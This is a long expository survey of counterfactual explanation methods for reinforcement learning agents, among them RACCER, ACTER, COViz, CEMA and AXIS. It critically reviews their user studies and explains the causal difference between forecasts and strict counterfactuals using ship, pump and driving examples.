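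This method produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, and the rest of its counterfactuals were still false. Huber and colleagues cleaned the training data by removing duplicate frames and randomly chosen actions, and by balancing the number of frames per action. Without these steps, the success rate for one Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45%.

Their user study gave participants harder tasks than finding a fault. The three Pacman agents had learned from different rewards: one from the game's normal score, which gives the most points for eating ghosts while they are blue, one from eating power pills, and one from staying alive. Participants saw five situations for each agent and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning one point per agent for a correct choice. Those who saw only the situations scored an average of 0.80 out of 3, those who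 also saw pictures from Olson's method scored 1.18, and those who saw the new pictures scored 1.65. The group with the new pictures scored significantly higher than each of the other two.

This gain is probably somewhat overstated. Ninety people took part, and the researchers excluded those who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or finished suspiciously fast. All 30 people in the group without counterfactuals remained, but only 23 of the 30 who were given the new pictures did. The first rule couldn't exclude anyone from the group without counterfactuals, so the people who remained in the group with the new pictures may have been more diligent on average.

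Participants also chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer. Although people understood the agents better in this study, neither kind of counterfactual helped them make that choice. The group without counterfactuals was significantly more satisfied with what they saw than the group with Olson's pictures, and the new pictures did not raise satisfaction either.

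### Requiring a path to the changed situation

Both picture methods can draw a situation that the agent could never get to. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, instead look for a sequence of actions that leads from the actual situation to one in which the agent would choose the other action. Their method scores each sequence by a weighted sum,

L = w₁R + w₂F + w₃S

and prefers low values. R, which they call reachability, is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions, calculated from its own estimates of the return from each. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent really chooses the other action when it arrives, since chance events along the way may change the situation.

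For example, suppose the weights are all 1 and the sequence length is divided by 20. One sequence has two actions, which the agent would take with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and it leads to the other choice in nine runs out of ten. Then R = 0.1, F = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and S = 0.1, so L = 0.8. A second sequence is just as reliable and needs only one action, but the agent would take that action only 5% of the time, so L = 0.05 + 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.1. RACCER would show the longer sequence, which has the lower L because the agent is more likely to follow it.

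The method finds good sequences by growing a tree of possible futures in a simulator. In each round, it starts from the actual situation, follows a branch that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, adds every possible next action at the end, and scores the new situations. It passes these scores back up the tree to guide the next round. After 300 rounds, it keeps only the situations in which the agent would choose the other action, and shows the best of them.

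In a five-by-five grid world where the agent has to shoot a dragon, every counterfactual from RACCER was possible under the rules and produced the intended action. Of those from GANterfactual-RL, 76% were possible and 58% produced the intended action. But RACCER found no counterfactual in 123 of 500 cases. In 80 of these, a well-trained agent would never take the action in question. This is a problem for operators, who are perhaps most likely to question an agent that never does what they would have done. If a steering agent never turned to port, an officer who asked why it hadn't would get no counterfactual. An interface could at least tell the officer that the search had found none.

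The method may also answer a different question from the officer's. It finds a later situation in which the agent would act differently, but the officer may be asking about the encounter as it stands. Gajcin and Dusparic accept this and call their explanations "prefactual", meaning they concern what could still happen.

Of the 153 people recruited online for the study, 121 passed attention checks and had their answers analysed. For each of two agents, they studied ten situations, each shown with the agent's action and two counterfactuals. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without any explanation. Participants who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly, compared with 70.94% for those shown GANterfactual-RL's, a statistically significant difference.

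Every group received explanations, so the study cannot show that either kind helped. The comparison also favoured RACCER, because Huber and colleagues had designed GANterfactual-RL for images, not for a grid of symbols. Participants had to say which agent would keep costs down and which would finish quickly. Those with RACCER were right 53% of the time and the others 59%, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. The RACCER group nevertheless rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and complete.

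### Changing what the agent did earlier

After an accident, people tend to ask what should have happened earlier. *ACTER* starts from a failure, such as a crash, and looks for changes to the last few actions that would have prevented it. Unlike the other methods, it produces action counterfactuals, because it leaves the starting situation alone and changes what the agent did in it. (Tools such as COViz also simulate an action that the agent rejected, but they start from a single decision and not from a failure.)

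Somebody first has to define what counts as a failure and how many past actions to consider. On a simulated highway, Gajcin and Dusparic considered the last five. Their program then replays the episode with altered actions while the other vehicles behave exactly as they did, and keeps only sequences that avoid the crash. It compares these sequences on four further properties:

- how close the new actions are to the original ones
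- how few actions have to change
- how recent the changes are
- how often the new sequence still avoids a crash when the other vehicles behave differently

These properties conflict. Changing one action at the last moment may avoid the crash only if the next car happens to brake, while changing three may work almost every time. *ACTER* scores each property separately instead of adding them up, and searches with an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II. The algorithm begins with slightly altered copies of the original sequence and creates new ones by combining and randomly changing them. It then pools the old and new sequences and first keeps those that no other sequence beats. One sequence beats another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. If too many sequences are equally good, the algorithm prefers those that differ most from the rest. The user gets several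 solutions and can choose, for example, between slowing down and changing lanes.

The driving agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes. *ACTER* found a way to avoid the crash in 89% of those 247 episodes, and where it succeeded, it found 2.36 alternatives on average. These alternatives also avoided a crash in about 85% of replays in which the other traffic behaved differently.

Sixty people recruited online took part in the user study. Each saw ten crashes with explanations, then nine new crashes without any, and had to say which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead. One group's explanations gave the full alternative, while the other group's identified only which action to change.

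| | Full alternative | Only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Found what to do instead | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The full explanations made no measurable difference, but participants who saw them rated them as more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt significantly more confident that they understood the agent. This may be worse than no effect, because operators who feel sure they understand a failure have less reason to look further.

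### Why people found the fault but could not prevent the crashes

The Space Invaders participants needed to notice that the ship stood still in every generated picture for the faulty agent, while other objects changed. Anyone who saw this ten times in a row could conclude that the agent ignored its ship, even without knowing how the agent makes decisions. Huber and colleagues make the same point, which explains how the pictures could reveal the fault even though they changed the agent's action less than a fifth of the time. Participants' reports also fit this explanation, since people with generated pictures most often said that they had relied mostly on the coloured highlights marking the changed areas.

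The highway task had no such constant. Each crash had its own remedy, and to find it, participants had to work out how several cars would move over the next few seconds. This takes knowledge of traffic, and examples of what one agent should have done teach only a little of it. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the long chains of events were too complex for people without experience of such systems, and say that experts might do better. Something similar seems to have happened in Pacman. An aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer, because it can eat blue ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. Knowing each agent's strategy was therefore not enough to pick the right one.

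The tests also differed in ways mostly unrelated to the explanations. The Space Invaders participants answered questions about the same two agents they had just studied in pictures, with a chart of their notes in front of them. The highway participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, each with only one correct solution. Their comparison group also received most of the same information, whereas Olson's comparison group received confusing frames. The highway study is therefore good evidence that a few worked examples do not teach novices to prevent crashes. Nobody tested whether seeing *ACTER*'s alternatives for a crash helps an engineer investigate that same crash, so the study provides little evidence about that use.

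### Beyond small games

These studies, from 2021 to 2024, used simple games and a simplified highway, and their participants were not operators. More recent work is somewhat closer to real systems. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, August 2026) applied four methods to a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent receives 38 inputs, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and decides how many bikes to move from one station to another.

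Two of the methods are newer versions of RACCER that replace the tree search with NSGA-II. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead the agent to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for different past actions that would have done so. The paper reports results for 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered a great deal:

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per counterfactual | Inputs changed (of 38) | Plausible |
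|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 16 hours | under 1 millisecond | about 26 | 82% |
| RACCER | none | 191 seconds | about 12 | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 seconds | about 22 | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 seconds | about 23 | 100% |

A counterfactual counted as implausible if, for example, a station held more bikes than it had room for. The three methods that search a simulator avoid this automatically, but they are slow. A driver could not wait three minutes, but a dispatcher planning the next van trip perhaps could, and so perhaps could a grid engineer with ten minutes to act, though the wait would use up much of that time.

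The number of changed inputs may be the bigger obstacle. Even the sparsest method changed about 12 of the 38 inputs on average, and it is hard to see what a dispatcher would learn from so many changes at once. The paper also accepted any other action as the alternative, so a counterfactual in which the agent moved six bikes instead of seven would presumably count. A dispatcher who asked why the bikes went to one station rather than another might not get an answer.

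The simulated city has only five stations, and Gajcin and colleagues say the methods that need a simulator still struggle to scale to real systems. They also acknowledge that not testing the explanations on people is a limitation.

Counterfactuals are easier to read when they describe the situation in fewer, more meaningful terms. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) does this for a strategy game in which one agent commands many units on a 16-by-16 map. The raw input has 27 values for each square, almost 7,000 in total. Experts replace these with counts, such as the number of enemy barracks, and a statistical model uses recorded games to estimate how a change in one count affects the others. A user can then ask, for example, what would happen if the agent had more long-range units.

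The answers are reliable only if the chosen counts include everything relevant. If an omitted factor affects two of the counts, the model may treat their correlation as cause and effect. In a small qualitative study, experts found the tool useful for inspecting the agent's strategy. This is encouraging, but their opinion of the tool doesn't show whether they could predict the agent's moves or correct its mistakes.

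## Simulating the action the AI did not choose

RACCER and the picture generators change the situation until the agent acts differently. An action counterfactual requires the situation to stay the same. A simulator makes this possible because it can save a situation exactly and restart from it any number of times.

When the ship's officer asks why the system turns to starboard instead of slowing down, the program would do the following:

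1. Save the state of the simulator, including the position, course and speed of every vessel.
2. Force the foil, so that the ship slows down.
3. Let a policy choose the ship's next actions until k steps have passed, while the simulator moves the other vessels.
4. Restore the saved state.
5. Run the fact, the turn to starboard, for the same number of steps.
6. Compare the two rollouts.

The designer has to choose the foil, the horizon k, who acts after the foil, and which differences to display.

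The foil, meaning the unchosen action to simulate, can be the one the agent rates second-best, the one it rates worst, or one the operator names. The second-best action is easy to find automatically, but simulating it answers the operator's question only if the operator had that alternative in mind.

The simulation has to run long enough for the consequences to appear. If two ships are three nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots, they meet after nine minutes, so a five-minute rollout ends too early to show whether they pass safely. An hour-long rollout would include many later decisions that have little to do with the turn.

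The simulator needs a policy for controlling the ship after the foil. If it uses the agent's own policy, the ship may turn to starboard at once, and the officer would see a few seconds of slowing down followed by the turn that the system had proposed anyway. Holding the reduced speed for the rest of the simulation avoids this, but then the simulated ship doesn't react even when any real crew would. The other vessels need policies too, and errors in those policies carry over into the comparison.

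The display can also affect which action the operator prefers. If it shows only how close the ships come to each other, slowing down may look as good as turning, even if slowing down delays the ship by 20 minutes.

Letting the agent's policy continue does have a theoretical advantage. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value Q(s, a) is the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. A single rollout of k steps gives a rough estimate of it:

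Q(s, a) ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Here V(sₖ) is the return that the agent expects from the situation at the end of the rollout. Agents trained this way choose the action with the highest Q-value, so a rollout that continues with the agent's policy shows one example of the futures that an action's Q-value averages over. A rollout of the officer's own plan may be more useful to the officer, but it does not show what the agent was comparing.

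### Two futures in one video

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a tool that follows this procedure closely and was built and tested on a simulated highway. The agent drives a green car and can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing. COViz records 200 drives. At every step, it forces the agent's second-best action, lets the agent's policy continue until seven steps have passed, then restores the situation and continues with the agent's preferred action. In the resulting video, a red rectangle starts on top of the green car and moves away from it as the two futures diverge.

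Two hundred drives produce far more pairs of futures than anyone could watch, so COViz ranks the situations by importance:

Im(s) = |V(s_fact) − V(s_foil)|

The two values are the agent's own estimates for the situations it reaches after seven steps, one following the chosen action and one following the foil. If the agent values the end of the chosen path at 40 and the end of the foil path at 31, the importance is the difference, 9. If the foil is a move to the left that the agent immediately reverses, the values might be 40 and 39.5, and the importance only 0.5. COViz shows the four situations with the highest importance, skipping any that overlap too much with one it has already picked.

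This score is good at finding the moments where the agent estimates that its choice matters most, but less good at finding the agent's mistakes. If training never taught the agent that a certain gap between cars is dangerous, it may give similar values to the actions being compared, and the situation will then not rank among the top four.

Amitai and colleagues also tried ranking situations by the gap between the actions' Q-values. This failed on the highway because, in the selected situations, the agent tended to return to its original path after the single forced action, so the two futures were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. A longer foil would often suit an officer's question better too, since an officer who asks about slowing down presumably means slowing down for more than a few seconds.

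COViz does most of its computing beforehand, when it searches 200 drives for four good examples. Answering an operator's question about one situation takes only two short rollouts.

### Splitting the expected return

The video shows what each action leads to, but viewers have to work out for themselves why the agent prefers one of the two futures. Amitai and colleagues therefore combined COViz with reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues had proposed as an explanation method in 2019. The designer splits the reward into meaningful parts, and the agent's network learns a separate Q-value for each part. On the highway there were three:

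Q(s, a) = Q_lanes(s, a) + Q_speed(s, a) + Q_right(s, a)

The three values are the rewards the agent expects from changing lanes, driving fast and driving in the right-hand lane. Suppose they are 2, 6 and 30 if the car stays in the right-hand lane, and 10, 9 and 14 if it moves left. The totals are 38 and 33, so the car stays. A bar chart of the three values for each action shows that the agent gives up some reward for speed and lane changes to get more for driving in the right-hand lane.

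The researchers trained three agents. All of them lost 3 points for a collision, but they earned different rewards for the three driving habits:

| Reward for | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Driving fast | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Keeping to the right-hand lane | 8 | 1 | 5 |

The network had no separate output for collisions, so the bars could not show how much a choice depended on avoiding a crash, which is probably what an operator would want to see first. Reward decomposition also has to be built into the agent before training, whereas COViz works with any agent that can rank its actions and runs in a simulator.

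### What viewers learned about the agents

In the first of two studies, 115 people recruited online (after exclusions) each saw one type of explanation for all three agents. A control group saw only summaries, which are clips of the agent driving, without alternatives or bars. For each agent, participants studied four situations and then judged which of two behaviours the agent cared about more, such as high speed or changing lanes. The second study had 49 participants after exclusions, and each of them saw all three types of explanation, one per agent. The scores are the average share of correct comparisons:

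| | Score, study 1 | Satisfaction (1–7), study 1 | Score, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.31 | 5.4 | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 4.9 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 5.06 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.64 | 5.29 | 0.63 |

In both studies, people did significantly better with the video and the bars together than with either alone. In the first study, people with both also did significantly better than people with summaries. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have contributed to its result, but the first study didn't have this problem and found nearly the same result. This is fairly good evidence that the two explanations complement each other. The gain was greatest for Agent 1, whose two most rewarded behaviours are hard to tell apart by watching.

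The case for COViz alone is much weaker. Amitai and colleagues describe it as beneficial by itself, but their article does not report a test comparing COViz alone with summaries. The difference between 0.42 and 0.31 comes from groups of 30 and 27 people and could be due to chance. COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly in either study.

It is also unclear how well participants did in absolute terms. The article calls the scores for COViz and reward decomposition better than random without giving the score that guessing would produce. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would score 0.5, and participants given either explanation would have done worse than chance. Perhaps the questions offered more options, or the scoring was stricter than the description suggests. The comparisons between groups hold either way, but a score of 0.42 is not good evidence that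 people understood the agents.

The researchers repeated the study with situations drawn at random from the drives instead of the most important ones. All the explanations were useful, and about equally so, when the situations were informative, but only the combination did better than chance when they weren't. This matters because operators can't choose which situations they need explained. A dispatcher or a ship's officer asks about the recommendation on the screen, and the second-best action may have a similar outcome.

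Participants tended to prefer the versions they scored lower with. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, although participants scored lowest with COViz and highest with the combination. One participant called the combination too confusing. A designer who relied on these rankings would have dropped the version participants scored highest with. In the first study, the group with summaries had the lowest score and the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

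The task measured whether people understood the agents' priorities. It did not require them to predict an action or decide whether to let the car go ahead.

### Finding the reason in a hundred simulations

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a program that answers questions about a self-driving car in traffic. CEMA works out the reason for the car's action instead of leaving that to the viewer. It builds on a theory by psychologists Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas that people choose causes by imagining many variations on what happened and citing whatever goes together with the event most consistently across them.

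Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and a passenger asks why the car is going to change lanes. CEMA rewinds the simulator to a point before the lane change and runs it forward 100 times. In each run, CEMA draws a destination and a path for every other vehicle, drawing likely ones more often. The car's planner chooses what the car does, and CEMA doesn't force it to choose the alternative. The car changes lanes in some runs and stays in its lane in others.

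To find reasons connected with the car's own goals, CEMA takes each part of the reward, such as travel time or sideways acceleration, and computes

Δ = (average in runs with the lane change) − (average in runs without it)

The part with the largest difference comes first in the answer. If the trip took an average of 14 seconds with the lane change and 19 without it, and no other part differed as much, the answer would be that changing lanes saves time.

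To find reasons that involve other vehicles, CEMA rewinds slightly further, to before the car's previous action. It describes each run by yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 braked or whether it was slower than the car. Then it fits a logistic regression that predicts from these features whether the car changed lanes, and takes the features with the largest weights as the causes. In this example, a passenger who asks follow-up questions learns that the lane change saves time because vehicle 1 will be slower, and that it will be slower because it is going to brake and turn right.

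CEMA still picked out the main causes with 20 vehicles in this scenario, which produced 180 features. The ranking also changed little when the researchers used far fewer than 100 runs or made the predictions of other drivers less accurate.

Gyevnar and colleagues compare Δ to the average treatment effect in a randomised trial. But a trial assigns the treatment at random, whereas the planner chooses when to change lanes. If it does so mostly in runs where vehicle 1 brakes hard, Δ will mix the effect of the lane change with the effect of the braking. COViz avoids this by starting both futures from the same situation and forcing the action in one of them. But it shows one alternative, while CEMA's hundred runs cover many ways the other drivers might behave.

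In a test of CEMA's explanations, 54 participants first wrote their own for four driving scenarios. Another 200 then rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. They rated CEMA's about as highly as the human ones, and slightly but significantly higher when CEMA's weren't labeled.

Participants who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars than those who answered beforehand. This difference can't be attributed to CEMA's explanations alone, because people wrote 25 of the 30 explanations in each scenario's pool. The study also didn't test whether readers understood the car better or whether the additional trust was deserved.

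### A language model that questions the simulator

CEMA needs a model that assigns probabilities to every other driver's actions, and a designer has to list the possible causes in advance. Its successor, AXIS, uses a language model to choose which alternatives to simulate. Much the same team described AXIS in a preprint, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, and later in a peer-reviewed version with the same title, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026).

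The language model can send four kinds of query to a driving simulator:

- ADD puts another vehicle on the road, with a starting point and a destination.
- REMOVE takes a vehicle out from the start.
- WHATIF makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre from a given moment.
- WHAT looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

When a user asks a question, AXIS turns the recorded scene into text that gives the vehicles' positions and speeds and names their manoeuvres, such as "follow lane" or "give way". The language model then works in rounds. In each round it writes one query, the simulator runs it, and AXIS turns the result into text, including the rewards for the car in question. The model then drafts an explanation. It can stop whenever it has enough information, and has to stop after ten rounds. It then writes a final answer from everything it has collected.

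One of the test scenarios resembles the lane change that CEMA explained. Vehicle 0 is driving in the right-hand lane when vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and slows down to turn right at a junction. Vehicle 2 is waiting at the junction to give way. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, and the user asks why. The paper illustrates the process with four queries:

| Query | Result | The model's conclusion |
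|---|---|---|
| WHAT was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | It was changing lanes to the right. | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane. |
| REMOVE vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane. | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1. |
| WHATIF vehicle 0 had followed its lane from step 40? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane. | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient. |
| WHAT was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | It was giving way. | Vehicle 2 had no influence on the decision. |

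The final answer is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down.

Removing vehicle 1 yields an input counterfactual, and forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane yields an action counterfactual. The two WHAT queries only look things up in the record, so they are not counterfactuals. The answer needs both counterfactuals because the first shows that vehicle 0 was reacting to vehicle 1, and the second shows what it gained by reacting.

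The simulations can correct a plausible guess. When GPT-4.1 answered the same question from the recorded scene alone, it wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space for vehicle 0 to drive faster. With AXIS, it wrote that vehicle 0 was avoiding a conflict with vehicle 1.

But nothing forces the language model to choose informative queries or to report the results faithfully. In one late round, Llama 3.3-70B removed a vehicle it had not asked about before, then based its explanation on that result alone, ignoring its earlier findings. It mostly recovered in the next round. Models with up to 7 billion parameters could not do the task and merely copied text from the scene description into their queries.

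The models did particularly badly with erratic drivers. In one scenario, a vehicle slows to a stop as if to turn left, then drives straight on, and the self-driving car hits it. The models' explanations of the collision mostly covered the self-driving car and left out the other driver's behaviour. None of their WHATIF queries had anyone driving irrationally, apparently because the models treated every driver as following the rules. They also did poorly when a building or another vehicle hid part of the scene. Accident investigators and supervising operators would most want explanations of both kinds of case.

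### The results for AXIS

The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on 22 questions across ten scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, did all the judging, and no people took part. It scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for preference. For correctness, it compared the explanation with the researchers' description of the scenario. For preference, it rated how detailed, satisfying, complete and helpful for judging trust the explanation was. It also used each explanation to predict the car's destination and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options each time.

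The table compares each model's explanations without and with AXIS. The paper gives the predictions as fractions, which correspond to these numbers of questions out of 22. (The text of the paper lists OpenAI's o1 among the models, but the results are for o4-mini.)

| Model | Correctness | Preference | Right destination | Right manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
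| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

With AXIS, correctness rose by at least 7% for all five models, and the judge predicted the destination better for four of them. Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that AXIS captures the causes better than the models do alone. The direction of the results supports this, but the margins of error are wide. The correctness scores have standard errors of 0.22 to 0.34, and the gains range from 0.23 to 0.64. If the scores with and without AXIS are treated as independent, no gain reaches twice its standard error. Each model answered the same questions both times, so a question-by-question comparison might be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report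 one.

The scoring also favoured AXIS. The researchers took its explanations from the best round, as rated by the same judge, while the models alone had no rounds to choose from. The preprint's results for each scenario allow a rough check, because they average over all rounds. Weighted by the number of questions, they show a gain in correctness of about 0.7 for DeepSeek-V3, between 0.2 and 0.3 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and almost nothing for Llama, with a small loss for DeepSeek-R1. This check is somewhat biased against AXIS, because it includes early drafts that the models wrote after only one or two simulations. AXIS probably helps some models, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

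The judge also made its predictions without an explanation, and got about 12 of 22 right for both the destination and the manoeuvre. It did slightly worse on both when given the explanations from DeepSeek-R1 with AXIS. Gyevnár and colleagues suspect that the explanations from the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, included so many causes that they confused the judge.

The falls in preference may reflect the judge's preference for detail more than the quality of the explanations. In its written reasons, the judge often cited the lack of exact times and distances. But the prompts instructed the models to leave out such raw data, on the reasonable assumption that people don't want to read it. Preference fell most for Llama, which was instructed to be especially brief.

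The reference descriptions contain at least one mistake too. In the first scenario, the car moves to the right-hand lane to prepare for a right turn, but the text in the preprint by Gyevnár and colleagues describes a lane change to the left. The judge may therefore have marked down correct answers to the two questions about that scenario.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well produce better questions and handle erratic drivers better, but that would not show whether the explanations help anyone. A driver or supervisor reads an explanation while watching the road or a screen, and might find a list of causes confusing, as the judge apparently did, or be satisfied by a fluent answer that is wrong. Gyevnár and colleagues named a study with people as the next step in 2025 and again in 2026, but none seems to have appeared.

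## What a simulated alternative does and does not show

Suppose the ship's officer watches two rollouts. In one, the ship turns to starboard and passes the other vessel at 900 metres. In the other, it slows down and passes at 150 metres. The officer may then reason as follows:

1. The simulator shows what would happen after each action.
2. The foil, slowing down, is the alternative I have in mind.
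3. After the foil, the simulated ship does what I would do next.
4. The difference in passing distance is why the system chose the turn.

So the display explains the recommendation and gives me a reason to accept it.

This conclusion contains two claims that need different support. The officer has a reason to turn, whatever the system's reasons were, if the rollouts simulate the sea and the ships accurately and the second rollout follows the officer's own plan. But the display explains the recommendation only if the system chose the turn because of the passing distance. An action can be good for reasons the system never used, and an officer who overlooks this may rely on the system in situations where it will fail.

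### Good outcomes and actual reasons

Suppose the planner ignores vessels shorter than 12 metres and heavily penalises port turns. The officer asks about turning to port, and the rollout shows the ship hitting a small fishing boat. The officer concludes that the planner chose starboard to avoid the boat. Starboard is the right choice, but the planner chose it because of the penalty on port turns. A week later, another small fishing boat is on the starboard side. The planner again proposes turning to starboard, and the officer approves, believing that it avoids fishing boats.

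Amitai and colleagues concede that COViz, their video of two futures, does not explicitly answer why the agent acted as it did. The best way to address that question is with an input counterfactual, which tests the planner instead of simulating what happens at sea. Someone deletes the fishing boat from the planner's input and runs the planner again. If it still proposes the starboard turn, the boat probably wasn't the reason. The boat could still be one of two reasons, each sufficient by itself, so displaying the planner's penalties also helps. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that finding the causes of a computer's decision is easier than finding the causes of natural events, because anyone with access can change the inputs and observe the output.

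### The operator's own plan

COViz normally uses the agent's second-best action as the foil, which may be an action no officer would think of. If the system proposes a turn of 30 degrees, its second choice might be a turn of 25 degrees. Both rollouts would look safe and almost identical, and the officer would learn nothing about slowing down.

The obvious fix is to let the operator choose the alternative to simulate. In AXIS, a system by Gyevnár and colleagues, a user can ask what would have happened if another vehicle had gone straight on. The simulator can still run only the manoeuvres its designers have defined, so an interface should show which manoeuvre it simulated and tell the operator when none matches the request.

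The simulated events after the foil can make it look safer or more dangerous to the officer than it really is. If the agent's policy takes over, it may react within a fraction of a second to every movement of the other vessel. Slowing down then looks safer than it would be with a human at the controls. The foil may also lead to a situation that the agent rarely met in training, because its own choices never led there. If the agent handles that situation badly, a good plan will look dangerous.

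The operator could specify the whole plan, but it is quicker to run the foil with several continuations, such as the agent's policy, a constant reduced speed and a typical crew's response. If the turn gives the better result with all of them, the operator doesn't need to know which continuation is the most realistic. If the ranking changes between continuations, the display should show that.

### Changing a reading and changing the pump

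The hardest claim to justify is that a simulator shows what would happen, partly because changing one thing in the world usually changes others.

In the pump example, the model advises a shutdown when s = 0.1(T − 80) + 0.5(v − 4) is above 0, and the readings are 86 °C and 5 mm/s. If only the vibration reading changes, it has to fall to 2.8 mm/s. Now suppose that vibration heats the pump, so that each mm/s adds 4 °C. If a technician lowers the vibration by x mm/s, the temperature falls by 4x degrees, and the score becomes

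s = 0.1(6 − 4x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 1.1 − 0.9x

This reaches 0 when x is about 1.22. Lowering the vibration to about 3.78 mm/s is therefore enough, because the temperature also falls, to about 81.1 °C.

Both answers are correct, but for different questions. For an operator who suspects a faulty vibration sensor, the relevant figure is 2.8 mm/s, because correcting a wrong reading does not cool the pump. For an operator about to order a repair, it is 3.78 mm/s. An operator who aims for 2.8 mm/s in a repair might pay for a new bearing when tightening a mounting would have been enough.

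The direction of the causal link matters too. If vibration heats the pump but heat doesn't make it vibrate, cooling the pump with water leaves the vibration at 5 mm/s, so the temperature has to fall to 75 °C, just as it does when only the reading changes.

Unlike the answer about the reading, which follows from the model's formula alone, the answer about the real pump also depends on how much vibration heats the pump and how long the pump takes to cool. If each mm/s actually adds only 2 °C, a repair that lowers the vibration to 3.78 mm/s leaves s at 0.24, and the model still advises a shutdown. The vibration would have to fall to about 3.43 mm/s. Just after the repair, the pump is still at 86 °C and s is 0.49, so the operator might conclude that the repair had failed when the pump only needed time to cool. A simulator can include both the heating and the delay if somebody has measured them.

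### A forecast and a counterfactual

A simulator that gets every cause right can still leave an operator with the wrong answer, because "what would happen" has two meanings. A forecast describes what an action tends to cause in situations like this one, while a strict counterfactual describes what would have happened on this particular occasion, given what did happen, if someone had acted differently.

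Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, separate the two with a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It uses a structural causal model, in which the situation, the action and chance together fully determine the outcome. The method has three steps:

1. Abduction: work out from what happened what the chance conditions must have been.
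2. Action: replace the action with the foil, and keep those chance conditions.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome.

A forecast skips the first step and draws new chance conditions each time.

Suppose a random number U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and action A succeeds if U is below 0.7. Action B follows one of two possible rules. The first is that B succeeds if U is below 0.6, and the second is that it succeeds if U is above 0.4. Under either rule, B succeeds 60% of the time. The operator chooses A, and it fails. Abduction shows that U was at least 0.7, so B would certainly have failed under the first rule and succeeded under the second.

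| | B succeeds if U is below 0.6 | B succeeds if U is above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| B succeeds | 60% of runs | 60% of runs |
| Only A succeeds | 10% of runs | 40% of runs |
| Only B succeeds | never | 30% of runs |
| B would have succeeded when A failed | never | always |

An engineer cannot distinguish the two rules by running separate rollouts of A and B. Under either rule, A succeeds in 70% of its rollouts and B in 60%, no matter how many the engineer runs. Real records have the same limitation, because nobody can try both actions on the same occasion.

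Both rules could describe real equipment. The first rule fits if U measures how severe a fault is and both remedies cure mild faults, but A also cures some slightly worse ones. The second rule is closer to the truth if restarting a controller cures electronic faults and replacing a bearing cures mechanical ones, because one remedy then tends to work where the other fails.

An operator who only wants the best chance of success can ignore the difference and choose 70% over 60%, because nothing has happened yet from which to infer U. The difference matters after an accident, when an investigator asks whether the operator's own plan would have prevented it. Oberst and Sontag compare this to medical malpractice cases, where a claimant has to show that the injury would not have occurred if the doctor had met the standard of care. An investigator who replays the foil with fresh random numbers gets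 a forecast, which may be useful but does not show whether the foil would have prevented that accident.

### Using the same random numbers

A simulator's chance events come from numbers the program generates. An engineer can record the numbers from one run and reuse them with a different action. Both ships then meet the same gust of wind at the same moment, and any difference between the rollouts comes from the action. In the example, the program would keep the value of U from the run in which A failed and use it to compute B's outcome.

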